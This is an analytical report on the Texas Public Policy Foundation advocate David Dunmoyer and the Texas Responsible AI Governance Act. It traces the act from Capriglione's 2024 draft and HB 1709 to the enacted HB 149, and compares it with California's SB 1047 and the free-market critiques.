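# David Dunmoyer on the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and State AI Regulation

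## Dunmoyer's work at the Texas Public Policy Foundation and his general view of AI

David Dunmoyer is a policy advocate at the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a conservative think tank in Austin, where he has worked on artificial intelligence, data privacy, cybersecurity and water. He publicly argued for a Texas AI law while the state legislature was preparing what became HB 149, the final version of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. The act became law in June 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Dunmoyer and his colleagues wanted a state AI law soon, although think tanks like TPPF often oppose new rules on business. They had largely worked out their reasons in earlier work on personal data.

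### Posts at TPPF

The oil executive Tim Dunn has helped lead TPPF for more than two decades, according to ProPublica. TPPF later added a technology campaign, Better Tech for Tomorrow. Greg Sindelar, TPPF's chief executive, promised a "conservative, values-driven approach" to innovation. *TPPF Launches Better Tech for Tomorrow Policy Initiative* lists broadband, data privacy, blockchain, "big tech censorship" and consumer protection among the campaign's subjects, but not AI. Zach Whiting, a former Iowa state senator, became the campaign's policy director and Dunmoyer's usual co-author.

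Dunmoyer came to TPPF after working for Republican leadership in Congress and in public affairs. He served as chief of staff under Sindelar and an earlier chief executive, Kevin Roberts. Author notes to a paper by Dunmoyer, Whiting and Welton show that for a time he held that job while also directing the Better Tech for Tomorrow campaign. He was still directing the campaign in 2025, when he and Whiting were hosting the *Rebel Tech* podcast for TPPF. The foundation's staff page, *David Dunmoyer*, now lists him as Associate Vice President of Campaigns and includes the technology campaign among his former jobs. The page is undated, and no dated source from late 2026 confirms that he holds the post.

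### Personal data as the first case

Before they worked on AI, while Dunmoyer was chief of staff, he and Whiting told a Texas study group in *Testimony Before the Work Group on Blockchain Matters* that innovation and policy "should serve humanity, not the other way around." They also described TPPF's approach as "light-touch". They later built their AI policy on the principle that technology and policy should serve people, and in much of that work they tried to combine it with a light-touch approach.

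Dunmoyer and Whiting's first long treatment of a technology question was *Why Texas Needs a Digital Bill of Rights*, a September 2022 privacy paper on how companies collect personal data, what data brokers do with it and how criminals exploit it. According to TPPF's summary, collection had become more granular, users had little control over it, and Texas had dealt with the problem only in pieces while other states and the European Union had passed general privacy laws. In one of the paper's examples, a service's users had to click ten times and work through misleading menus to reach a more private setting. Dunmoyer and Whiting proposed giving Texans the right to know what data a company held, correct it, delete it and opt out of its use. The Cannon Online's *Texas Needs a Digital Bill of Rights* adds a guarantee against discrimination for anyone who exercised those rights.

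The legislature took up the subject in 2023 with HB 4, which became the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. Testifying for the bill on TPPF's behalf, Dunmoyer called privacy reform the campaign's most important technology issue. He said the law would set guardrails for "responsible innovation" while protecting personal data and "recognizing it as property of the individual." On this view, a company that harvests data without permission is taking someone's property, and a conservative could easily favour regulation to stop it because protecting property is an ordinary job for the state.

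"Property" overstates what HB 4 gives people, though. Owners can normally sell what they own and sue anyone who takes it. *Promise and Peril* (Whiting and Dunmoyer, 2024), a later report on AI, lists the rights that HB 4 grants: to know, access, correct and delete data, to opt out, and to appeal. These rights let people control records that belong to someone else, and the attorney general enforces them.

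Several legal terms that arise in the enforcement of HB 4 also matter in later disputes over AI law. A *private right of action* lets individuals sue over a violation themselves, but Texas has preferred to leave enforcement of its technology laws to the state. HB 4 includes a *cure period*, which gives an accused company time to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. *Preemption* occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower one's, so a Texas statute can displace a city's rules and an act of Congress can displace the Texas statute. AI bills have added the *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that lets companies test systems for a limited time with some rules waived.

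Dunmoyer kept to this approach after AI had become his main subject. On 15 May 2025 he appeared before the State Affairs committee in support of HB 186, a bill on minors and social media. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) shows that he spoke for TPPF, that the technology trade associations NetChoice and CCIA opposed the bill, and that a representative of Meta registered against it. The list does not give reasons for these positions, but Dunmoyer's support for a consumer-protection bill that the industry opposed is what one would expect from his privacy work.

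### The view of AI in *Promise and Peril*

*Promise and Peril* appeared in November 2024, with Whiting as first author, and runs to more than 120 pages. Its general outlook comes from the media critic Neil Postman, who held that a new technology changes a whole society, as a drop of red dye colors a whole beaker of water. Whiting and Dunmoyer think AI is a change of that sort, and they make human dignity the test for any law about it. They regard technology as a tool that people can use well or badly. AI that augments human effort passes their test, but they write that "allowing it to surpass, replace, or defeat humanity is, in a word, bad."

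Whiting and Dunmoyer apply this to two kinds of system that they described in 2024 as strictly theoretical: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human learning and flexibility across tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would outperform the best human minds in every field. They write that both "could present a serious risk to humanity". They single out OpenAI's stated aim of building systems "generally smarter than humans" as the noteworthy part of its mission. A footnote retells a quarrel from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, in which Google's Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specist" for preferring his own species. Whiting and Dunmoyer are content to be called the same. They also tell lawmakers not to let either doom or "transhumanistic idealism" set the tone of policy.

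This is a stronger position on advanced AI than one might expect from a state think tank writing about consumer law, but the argument for it is thin. The passage relies on warnings from "credible actors" that AI could eradicate humankind, and doesn't explain how that would happen or how likely it is. The report also defines AGI inconsistently. One chapter describes it as self-aware and conscious, while the policy chapter requires only that it learn and perceive at a human level, which is a much lower bar and a different worry. The rule that technology should never "surpass human intelligence" can't be meant quite literally, because the report reproduces a Google DeepMind table in which the chess engine Stockfish and the protein model AlphaFold already outperform every human at their tasks. The rule is presumably aimed at general systems that surpass people, and at a loss of human control.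 None of the report's policy recommendations, which mostly concern consumer protection, would cap what a model can do.

Their case for acting early is better developed and is based on the fight over privacy. With social media, smart devices and biometrics, they argue, legislators let innovation go ahead and then had to "redress grievances" after consumers had been harmed. Delay also makes regulation harder, because companies that have grown large on a harmful practice can resist a law against it and then dismiss whatever passes as "too little, too late". So a legislature has the most freedom to act before an industry's practices are established.

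The second half of that argument does not depend on any forecast about AI. The first half is weaker, because lawmakers who act early have to guess which practices to forbid, while the privacy laws came late enough for lawmakers to know.

### Texas against California

In June 2024 TPPF published an article contrasting Texas's approach to AI with California's. It is unclear who wrote it. TPPF's copy has no byline. A Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025) paper on the moratorium proposed in Congress, which would bar enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, links to what is probably the same article in The Federalist, dated 11 June 2024, but doesn't name a writer. Dunmoyer made similar points in a 2024 interview with KTRH's *Intel Briefing*. This report therefore attributes the article's claims to TPPF and only the interview's claims to Dunmoyer.

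TPPF opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, which had passed the state Senate in May, according to ALEC Action (2024), another opponent. TPPF wrote that developers would have to show there was "no possibility" of a hazardous capability before they could begin training, and that this standard would be hard for big companies and fatal for small ones. But according to the bill's digest, which Whiting and Dunmoyer quote in *Promise and Peril*, a developer had to determine "whether it can make a positive safety determination" before training. A model without that determination needed a full-shutdown capability, which would make little sense if the bill banned training it. TPPF had treated a test of which rules applied as a ban on training models that failed it, and Whiting and Dunmoyer's own paraphrase in November leans toward the same reading.

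TPPF's other main objection concerned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would have created. The digest does include the phrase "fostering equitable innovation", and TPPF connected it to Google's Gemini, which had produced historically false images of the American founders. Dunmoyer told KTRH that California was "regulating DEIA" (diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility) into its AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* describes a very different purpose for the cluster, which was to give academics and others computing power they could not otherwise afford. Providing that computing power would not control what private companies' models produce.

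In *The California Approach*, TPPF also said that the bill's definitions were vague, a common complaint among opponents, and that lawmakers had shut out key stakeholders. The claim about stakeholders is hard to reconcile with *Promise and Peril*, which describes the AI company Anthropic proposing changes to the bill and opponents submitting a detailed letter.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. According to the press account that Whiting and Dunmoyer cite, Newsom vetoed the bill because it focused on the biggest systems without considering the technology's potential risks and harms. State senator Scott Wiener later came back with SB 53, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

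Whiting and Dunmoyer's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with their case for acting early. The bill dealt with the large models from which AGI would most plausibly come, and they rejected it as a burden on innovation. They cited Anthropic's suggestion of "outcome-based deterrence", under which companies choose their own safety protocols and are liable for any catastrophe they cause. But they had argued that law made after the harm comes too late, and liability is least useful against the danger they feared most.

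TPPF contrasted California's haste with Texas's legislative calendar. The Texas Legislature meets in regular session every two years, and TPPF argued that the gap gives members time to study trade-offs and "do things right rather than first". A 2019 law had encouraged state agencies to use AI, and in 2020 the Texas Workforce Commission used a chatbot named Larry to help clear a backlog of unemployment claims. Lawmakers later judged that the 2019 law had too few oversight tools. In 2023 Rep. Giovanni Capriglione and Sen. Tan Parker passed HB 2060, which created an advisory council to inventory agencies' AI systems and report by 1 December 2024. A House select committee examined private companies' use of AI, and Capriglione gathered stakeholders to work on a general bill.

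Dunmoyer praised this pace to KTRH as a way to protect people without "regulating AI and emerging tech out of existence." The hearings were substantive, but a bill that fails in one regular session ordinarily waits two years for the next, which is hard to reconcile with the case for acting before harm sets in. By November, Whiting and Dunmoyer were insisting that Texas "must act" in the 2025 session.

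They thought a state had to act because Congress had not. TPPF's June article dated the last substantial national technology laws to the 1990s and dismissed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as "largely ceremonial". In the fuller account in *Promise and Peril*, Whiting and Dunmoyer call the same order "sweeping", with more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies, and list several AI provisions that Congress had enacted since 2018. Most of those provisions concerned research, defence or the government's own use of AI. The complaint about Congress does hold for general rules for private companies, and they wanted Texas to write such rules as a model for other states.

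## The first draft of the Texas act and what Dunmoyer had recommended

Capriglione circulated a draft of his general AI bill in autumn 2024 and filed a revised version as HB 1709 on 23 December, before the 2025 session began. Both versions are called the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA. Whiting and Dunmoyer published *Promise and Peril* between the two. Its policy chapter calls for a comprehensive Texas law but doesn't discuss Capriglione's draft, so readers can see where they agreed with him only by comparing its recommendations with the draft in detail.

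### What the two versions required

In both versions of Capriglione's bill, the duties for companies roughly resemble those in Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the banned uses roughly resemble those in the European Union's AI Act. Colorado regulates *high-risk AI systems*, which make or strongly influence "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, credit, housing or health care. It sets separate duties for the *developer*, who builds a system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The EU act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and bans the unacceptable ones. Fortune (2025) described HB 1709 as similar to the Colorado law and wrote that both arguably drew heavily on the European one.

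In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball traced the design to a working group of state policymakers convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other legislators on the group's steering committee had introduced similar bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia.

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the 2024 draft, covered companies that did business in Texas or whose products Texans used, except small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a "contributing factor" in one, and almost any input that a company meant to weigh with others would count as a contributing factor. The list of consequential decisions was longer than Colorado's, covering decisions about food, water, electricity, transport, elections and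 criminal sentencing, among others.

Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the text of HB 1709, replaced the draft's contributing factor with a "substantial factor", which had to be likely to change the outcome and to weigh more than any other factor. This considerably narrowed the definition of a high-risk system. A bank that gave an AI score the same weight as income and credit history would have had a high-risk system under the draft, but probably not under HB 1709.

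The main duty in both versions was to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination". The draft defined this as unlawful "differential treatment or impact", while HB 1709 referred only to unlawful discrimination. Before supplying a high-risk system, a developer had to give the deployer a written report on its proper uses, known limits, performance and training data. Both developers and deployers needed a risk management policy. A deployer that had reason to think a system broke the rules had to stop using it until it was fixed.

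Deployers also had to write impact assessments covering what a system was for, what data it used, how the company monitored it and whether it risked discriminating. The draft required one twice a year and HB 1709 once a year, with another after any substantial modification. HB 1709 also let a company reuse a similar assessment written for another law. It dropped the draft's requirement that deployers assign trained people with real authority to oversee consequential decisions.

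Companies had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, even if this was obvious. The notice had to explain what the system might decide, which factors it would use and how humans were involved. A consumer could appeal a harmful decision and get an explanation from the deployer, though neither text specifies who would hear the appeal or how long it could take. Both versions also amended HB 4, the state's privacy law, to let people find out whether a company used their data in AI and opt out of having that data sold for that purpose.

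Some uses were illegal no matter how much care a company took. Both versions banned harmful subliminal or deceptive manipulation, social scoring, exploiting personal traits to cause harm, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Both also restricted the use of biometric data such as face scans. Only the draft banned systems that could infer a person's emotions without consent.

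The attorney general would enforce the act, after giving a company 30 days to cure a violation. HB 1709 raised the fine for an uncured violation from $5,000–$10,000 to $50,000–$100,000, and the fine for a banned use from $40,000–$100,000 to $80,000–$200,000. It also let state agencies suspend or revoke the licences of people who broke the bans.

The draft included a limited private right of action. A consumer affected by a banned use could sue, and a court could declare the practice unlawful, order the company to stop and award legal costs, but not damages. HB 1709 removed this right.

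Both versions created a regulatory sandbox that waived most of the act's duties for up to 36 months. The bans still applied, and participants had to report every quarter. A new AI council, attached to the governor's office, would advise state agencies and could adopt rules, including "standards for ethical artificial intelligence development and deployment". HB 1709 enlarged the council from eight members to ten by adding two nonvoting legislators, and required it to look for laws that impede innovation. According to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024), a full copy of HB 1709, the bill also offered grants for AI training and would have taken effect on 1 September 2025.

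### What Whiting and Dunmoyer had recommended

Whiting and Dunmoyer wanted any Texas AI bill to be "the strongest consumer protection bill in the nation." They proposed rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, a ban on unacceptable uses, and voluntary standards for everyone. They acknowledged that the EU and Colorado also regulate by risk, but wrote that this "is not an endorsement of their laws." They used both laws as case studies and borrowed a good deal from them. They called the distinction between developers and deployers "critical in a Texas bill," and the duties they proposed for each are close to those in Capriglione's draft.

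| Subject | Whiting and Dunmoyer | 2024 draft | HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Yes | Twice a year | Once a year |
| Third-party audits | Yes, as the "gold standard" | No | No, though an outside firm could write the assessment |
| Notice and appeal | Yes, preferably with the user's consent | Yes, without consent | Yes, without consent |
| Presumption of reasonable care | For following recognised standards | For meeting the act's own duties | For meeting the act's own duties |
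| Cure process | Yes | 30 days | 30 days |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general, and consumers over banned uses | Attorney general, and licensing agencies over banned uses |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in schools and workplaces | Ban everywhere without consent | No ban |

HB 1709 came closer to Whiting and Dunmoyer's recommendations by removing private lawsuits. They had warned that these would clog the courts and undo decades of effort to limit litigation in Texas. They preferred strong fines under the state's existing deceptive trade practices law, because the attorney general already had a privacy team that could also take AI cases. There is no evidence that their report caused the change.

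Several of their proposals went further than HB 1709. Capriglione left third-party audits, which would probably have been the most expensive proposal, out of both versions. They also suggested letting people opt out of having their data used to train a model, while HB 1709 covered only the sale of data. They wanted minimum safeguards for general-purpose models, for which the bill required little beyond keeping records of training data.

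Both the proposal and the bill included a presumption of reasonable care, but it would have worked differently in each. Under Whiting and Dunmoyer's proposal, if a company followed an outside standard, such as the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a court would presume that it had acted properly unless someone showed otherwise. Capriglione's bill gave the presumption to companies that had met their duties under the act, which is nearly circular because one of those duties was to use reasonable care. The bill told companies to consider the NIST framework when they wrote their risk policies, but following it earned them no protection by itself.

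Whiting and Dunmoyer objected to requirements that apply before a company trains a model or puts it on the market. They thought the EU act and California's SB 1047 both demanded too much disclosure and reporting at that stage. HB 1709 mostly avoided such requirements. It required no approval before training, and it barred the attorney general from seeking penalties over systems still isolated from customers. It did require a risk policy before deployment and a developer's report before a system changed hands. It is hard to tell whether they would have objected to this, because they had recommended a developer's statement of intended uses themselves, and such a statement is not much use after the deployer has started using the system.

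### What Dunmoyer said about the bill

No public criticism or endorsement by Dunmoyer of the 2024 draft or HB 1709 is known. The nearest thing is a panel that TPPF held in Austin on 21 November 2024, while the draft was circulating. The event page from the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2024) lists Dunmoyer as moderator and Capriglione and Whiting among the speakers. The Dallas Express reported that Dunmoyer said TPPF would work for the "strongest, most pro-innovation, pro-consumer AI bill in the country". In that remark, he did not say whether Capriglione's draft met that standard. Capriglione told the same audience that he was still drafting and that a bill everybody likes is hard to write.

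Other material from the period doesn't settle the matter. Whiting, not Dunmoyer, told KTRH in *Will Texas Lead The Way In A-I policy?* (2024) that "this law in Texas could be the model for other states". Dunmoyer interviewed Capriglione on *Rebel Tech*, the podcast he hosts with Whiting, but the episode is undated and its description gives only Capriglione's vision. Dunmoyer's remarks in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) concern HB 149, the narrower bill that replaced HB 1709. His support for HB 149 doesn't show that he disliked the earlier bill, since he could have supported a weaker one because it could pass.

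### The free-market case against it

Late in 2024 a coalition of other groups on the free-market right wrote to Texas lawmakers to oppose the draft. Americans for Tax Reform, which signed the letter, counted more than 20 organisations. TPPF is not listed as a signatory in Texas Policy Research's copy of the letter or in *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, the copy published by the R Street Institute, which also signed. This is weak evidence about TPPF's views, since the coalition may not have asked it to sign.

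The coalition called the draft a "restrictive, blue-state model" whose compliance costs would drive investment away and discourage open-source projects. It preferred Utah's lighter law. It also claimed that the draft would particularly burden small businesses, but didn't mention that the draft exempted them. Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* complained more fairly that HB 1709's exemption did little for mid-sized firms and for startups that hoped to grow. Whiting and Dunmoyer would not necessarily have been more lenient with smaller businesses, since they left open which businesses a law should cover and described exemptions as "less desirable", though politically realistic.

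Whiting and Dunmoyer answered the general objection about costs by saying that the industry had made the same complaint about privacy and child-safety laws and already complied with similar requirements. They agreed that lawmakers should avoid undue burdens, but did not estimate what their own proposals would cost.

The coalition wanted Texas to apply current laws to AI, and the Reason Foundation called HB 1709 redundant because federal law already prohibits discrimination in hiring and lending. Whiting and Dunmoyer doubted that existing law covered AI so completely. Even if it did, they argued, it left a confusing mix of state and federal rules, civil and criminal penalties, and different enforcers, with no clear way to divide liability between the parties. They thought lawmakers should settle these questions instead of leaving them to the courts. They also considered adding AI to the wording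 of existing statutes, a change that people who say those statutes already apply should have no reason to oppose. But they preferred a single law with a single enforcer.

This is a good answer on liability. If an employer buys a screening tool that turns out to be biased, it helps both the employer and the vendor to know in advance who had to check for what. The answer is less convincing on overlapping laws, because a Texas statute would leave federal discrimination law in place and add another layer. The Reason Foundation was also right that HB 1709 outlawed no new kind of discrimination, since its definition covered only what was already illegal. The bill would have added duties to look for discrimination beforehand and extended them to developers and distributors.

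Ball objected most to this preventive part. His main concern was *disparate impact*, a worse outcome for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In a second Hyperdimensional essay, on HB 1709, he welcomed the new definition of algorithmic discrimination but thought it changed little, because courts already accept disparate-impact claims. He added that the bill made no sense without such claims, because if only deliberate discrimination counted, companies would be filling in forms to say they did not mean to discriminate. He is right about the impact assessments, but notices and explanations would still help someone refused a loan by a faulty system. Whiting and Dunmoyer recommend protection against discrimination in their policy chapter but don't discuss disparate impact.

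Ball illustrated the paperwork with an employer who uses AI at seven points in hiring, from writing the job description and placing advertisements to filtering applicants and setting a salary. He thought that each use would need its own assessment, and that an employer who wrote none could face fines of $350,000 to $1.4 million. The example overstates the bill in several ways:

- **The test for high risk.** A system had to outweigh every other factor in a consequential decision. A tool that ranks or filters applicants might meet this test, but one that drafts a job description hardly could.
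- **The fines.** Seven violations at the ordinary rate come to at most $700,000. The higher figure matches the maximum for banned uses.
- **The cure period.** An employer who had not heard of the law would have had 30 days to write the assessments before any fine.
- **The definition of a consumer.** HB 1709 excluded people acting "in a commercial or employment context", while listing employment among the decisions it covered. It is unclear whether job applicants had any protection at all.

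The Reason Foundation used a similar example, a tool that ranks résumés, and claimed that the bill covered AI in these fields regardless of how much the AI influenced a decision. This claim was more accurate for the draft than for HB 1709.

Ball's criticism of the draft's banned uses was stronger. Language models can often tell a user's mood from text, so a ban on any system "capable of inferring" emotions without consent could have outlawed most of them. The draft also banned systems capable of inferring someone's sex or politics from biometric data, which a model that processes speech can do. In HB 1709, Capriglione removed the emotion ban and limited the biometric one to systems built for that specific purpose. The bill still banned any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual images, which might cover a general image generator even if its developer had worked hard to prevent such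 use.

Ball also called the proposed AI council the most powerful AI regulator in America, because he read its rulemaking power as covering nearly everything about AI. The wording of that power is loose enough to cause concern, but the council could adopt only rules "necessary to administer its duties", which were largely to advise and recommend. The act's fines were for violations of a separate chapter, and neither version set a penalty for breaking a council rule. Whiting and Dunmoyer's policy chapter didn't propose a council.

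The critics and TPPF's researchers agreed about private lawsuits. The Reason Foundation warned that HB 1709 would bring a wave of suits like those under Illinois's biometric privacy law, but Capriglione had already removed the right to sue from the filed text, as Ball noted with approval. The Reason Foundation also discussed an emotion recognition rule that the filed text no longer contained, and Texas Scorecard listed the same rule when it reported the filing. Some of the public argument about HB 1709 was therefore about the earlier draft.

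The changes did not win over the bill's opponents. *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), a January commentary in Bloomberg Government, said the bill would impose the country's strictest state-level restrictions on AI. In testimony that March, Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at Americans for Prosperity who had signed the coalition letter, compared the bill to one that Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin had just vetoed. By then Capriglione had moved on to HB 149. According to The Texas Tribune, the technology industry had objected that HB 1709 was too broad and burdensome. The bill never reached a House committee.

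## The narrowed law and Dunmoyer's case for it

Capriglione filed HB 149 on 14 March 2025, the last day for new bills. He kept the name Texas Responsible AI Governance Act but dropped the Colorado model. Companies would no longer have to assess and document their high-risk systems. Instead, the bill banned a short list of abuses, and most of the bans applied only when the abuse was deliberate. Dunmoyer testified for the bill in both chambers.

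### How HB 149 replaced HB 1709

According to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI and talk of a race with China had strengthened free-market criticism of HB 1709. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticised that bill, called the new one a "sensible course correction". Capriglione later told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, while Texas wanted to prevent and respond to harm from misuse without being "overburdensome".

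The bill Capriglione filed was still broader than the law that passed. It let consumers appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights. It also banned AI that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint and barred online services from using AI to restrict users for their political speech.

The viewpoint clause drew most of the opposition. Czerniawski, testifying for Americans for Prosperity, welcomed the narrower bill but asked the House committee to reject it. He argued that the clause treated political viewpoint as a protected class and infringed companies' right to free speech. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had recognised social media platforms' editorial discretion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. If lawmakers were worried about censorship, he thought, they should restrain officials who pressure platforms. NetChoice, which had brought that case,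 accused Texas of trying to relitigate it.

The House committee then unanimously approved a substantially rewritten bill, according to TCJL's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*. The text the House passed had neither the viewpoint clause nor the right of appeal. Dunmoyer had testified for the bill in March (*TPPF's David Dunmoyer Testifies in support of HB 149*, 2025), when the filed text contained both. He is not known to have replied publicly to NetChoice or Americans for Prosperity. His support for the whole bill doesn't show what he thought of the viewpoint clause, though "big tech censorship" was one of his campaign's original subjects.

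By the Senate hearing on 1 May, most of the opposition had gone. The Texas Legislature's witness list shows two people testifying in favour, Dunmoyer for TPPF and a Houston man for himself. The trade group TechNet, the Texas Association of Business and the facial recognition company Clearview AI testified without taking a side. Americans for Prosperity also registered as neutral, and nobody registered against. The Senate passed the bill 31–0 on 23 May, the House accepted the Senate's changes 121–17 a week later, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June.

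### What the law bans

Most of the bans in Capriglione's final text depend on what a developer or deployer intended, and two of them bind only government bodies.

| Banned conduct | Who must obey | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | The system was built or used in a way that "intentionally aims" at this |
| Social scoring | Government | Intent to assign a score that leads, or may lead, to unfair treatment or a breach of rights |
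| Identifying people from biometric data or scraped images without consent | Government | A purpose of identifying a specific person, and a breach of that person's rights |
| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Everyone | This was the "sole intent" |
| Discriminating against a protected class | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Everyone | This was the "sole intent" |
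| Sexual text chat in which the system imitates a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution |

"Sole intent" is a demanding test. A company that releases a general image generator has other purposes for it, so the deepfake ban would not apply even if many users made illegal images. This removes the problem with HB 1709's ban on any system "capable of producing" such images, but it also exempts a developer who knows about the abuse and does little to stop it. The ban on infringing constitutional rights probably adds little for private companies, since the Constitution mostly restrains governments.

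Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told the IAPP that each of the bans on private companies includes an element of intent. The one exception is HB 149's ban on violations of the state's older biometric privacy law, which requires companies to get informed consent before they capture face scans, fingerprints and similar identifiers for commercial purposes. That law applies even without a bad motive. HB 149 made it stricter by specifying that a photograph on the internet doesn't count as consent unless the person in it made it public. But HB 149 also exempted the use of biometric data to train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular individual.

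Government agencies must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, even if this is obvious, and may do so through a link to another web page. Health care providers must tell patients when they use AI in treatment, and the wording appears to cover private doctors. The act does not require other private companies to disclose their use of AI.

Public agencies must also follow SB 1964, a companion law by Senator Tan Parker. The House committee's version, *C.S.S.B. No. 1964*, defines "consequential decision" and a category of "heightened scrutiny" systems. Some of the risk-based approach therefore survived for government after Capriglione dropped it for business.

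### How the state enforces it

Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, apart from a limited role for licensing agencies. Consumers can complain through a website, and a complaint allows the attorney general to demand information about a system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company written notice and wait 60 days, twice as long as under HB 1709. A company that fixes the violation in that time, documents the repair and changes its internal policies cannot be sued.

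If it doesn't, the penalty is $10,000–$12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000–$200,000 for one it considers uncurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000–$40,000 a day. If a court has found a violation and the attorney general recommends further sanctions, a licensing agency can add a fine of up to $100,000 or revoke a licence.

The law also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". Nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care, so this is probably a leftover from HB 1709.

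The sandbox keeps HB 1709's 36-month limit and quarterly reports. The Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, runs it. Participants benefit from relief from other Texas laws, mainly the need for a state licence, because HB 149 has few duties to waive and its bans still apply to them.

A seven-member council can study AI, train agencies and advise the legislature. It cannot adopt binding rules, and this resolves Dean Ball's main objection to the council in earlier versions of the bill.

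Agencies may leave their duties under the act undone in any year for which the legislature does not fund them. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the cost at about $24.9 million through August 2027 and noted that the bill appropriated nothing. Texas Policy Research's *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* explains that the cost was one reason another Austin group opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it.

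### Dunmoyer's case for the law

When the House passed the bill in April, Dunmoyer called it a "responsible, light touch framework" in a press release from the Texas Public Policy Foundation. He contrasted it with California, which he thought had failed to give businesses certainty. He gave his fullest published defence to The Texas Tribune in May, when he repeated his argument for acting early, or "getting AI policy right before the whole horse is out of the barn". He also made four claims about the bill that readers can check against its text.

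Dunmoyer said that the law focuses on outcomes, by setting boundaries around what AI may not do, and increases transparency. The law does leave companies free to choose how they develop AI. But most of its bans depend on intent, and a harmful outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. A lender whose system rejects qualified women because of faulty data has not broken the law, while someone who deploys a system meant to encourage suicide has, even if nobody is hurt. Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins, whom the same article quotes, used "outcomes" in the more usual sense of holding people accountable for harm whatever tools they used. The law increases transparency mostly in government and health care.

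Dunmoyer also said that the bill "seeks an environment of compliance rather than punishment". The 60-day cure period and a defence for companies that discover a violation through their own testing support this claim. But these protections fit oddly with the bans, because they make sense for companies that make honest mistakes, and such companies have usually not violated HB 149. Outside the biometric rules, the cure period mainly helps companies that acted deliberately or that the attorney general wrongly suspects. For an innocent company, the more likely burden is the investigation, which a single complaint can start.

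His third claim was that the industry would get "clear rules of the road". This is true for most businesses, which can comply by not setting out to do any of the listed things. The rules are less clear for general-purpose systems. NetChoice complained that the bill's unclear definition of intent would make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The House addressed much of this objection by adding that a defendant is not liable when another person misuses its system. The final law still doesn't define intent, and it omits the filed bill's instruction that courts consider marketing materials and terms of use when judging the purpose of a system that makes sexual images. Under the law, disparate impact alone cannot prove an intent to discriminate, but the law doesn't specify what else a court should look for.

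The last claim, that companies would get "protection against a litigious hellscape", is accurate for this act, which does not allow private lawsuits over violations. But HB 1709 had already removed private lawsuits, so this was no advantage over the earlier bill. People can still sue under other laws, including federal discrimination law.

Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, thought the lack of private lawsuits was a serious flaw. He liked the bill's focus on "real harms" rather than science fiction, but told the Tribune that laws like it often leave people's rights unprotected. He said such laws can't be enforced effectively unless citizens can sue. Dunmoyer replied that Texans could complain online to the attorney general, whom he called "a new sheriff in Texas' digital town".

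This answers only part of Welch's objection. The attorney general may investigate a complaint but does not have to, and the penalties go to the state, with nothing set aside for the person harmed. The Capriglione text that the House passed required a company that cured a violation to tell the person who had complained, if technically feasible, but the final law dropped even that requirement. Dunmoyer's worry about mass litigation is reasonable, but the limited right to sue in the 2024 draft, which excluded damages, would have been a compromise.

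### An insurer that wrongly refuses 5,000 homeowners

To show how costly the law could be, Capriglione told the IAPP that if an insurance company used an AI tool to evaluate homeowners and it wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 of them, the company could be liable for each denial. Whether the company would have violated either bill depends on why the tool made the errors.

Suppose first that the tool misread photographs of roofs, and that its errors affected all kinds of people. This would not be discrimination under either bill. If the tool was the main factor in the refusals and the insurer was too large for the small-business exemption, HB 1709 would still have required the insurer to do an impact assessment, which might have caught the fault. It would also have given the homeowners notice of the AI's role and a right to appeal. HB 149 does not impose any of these requirements on insurers.

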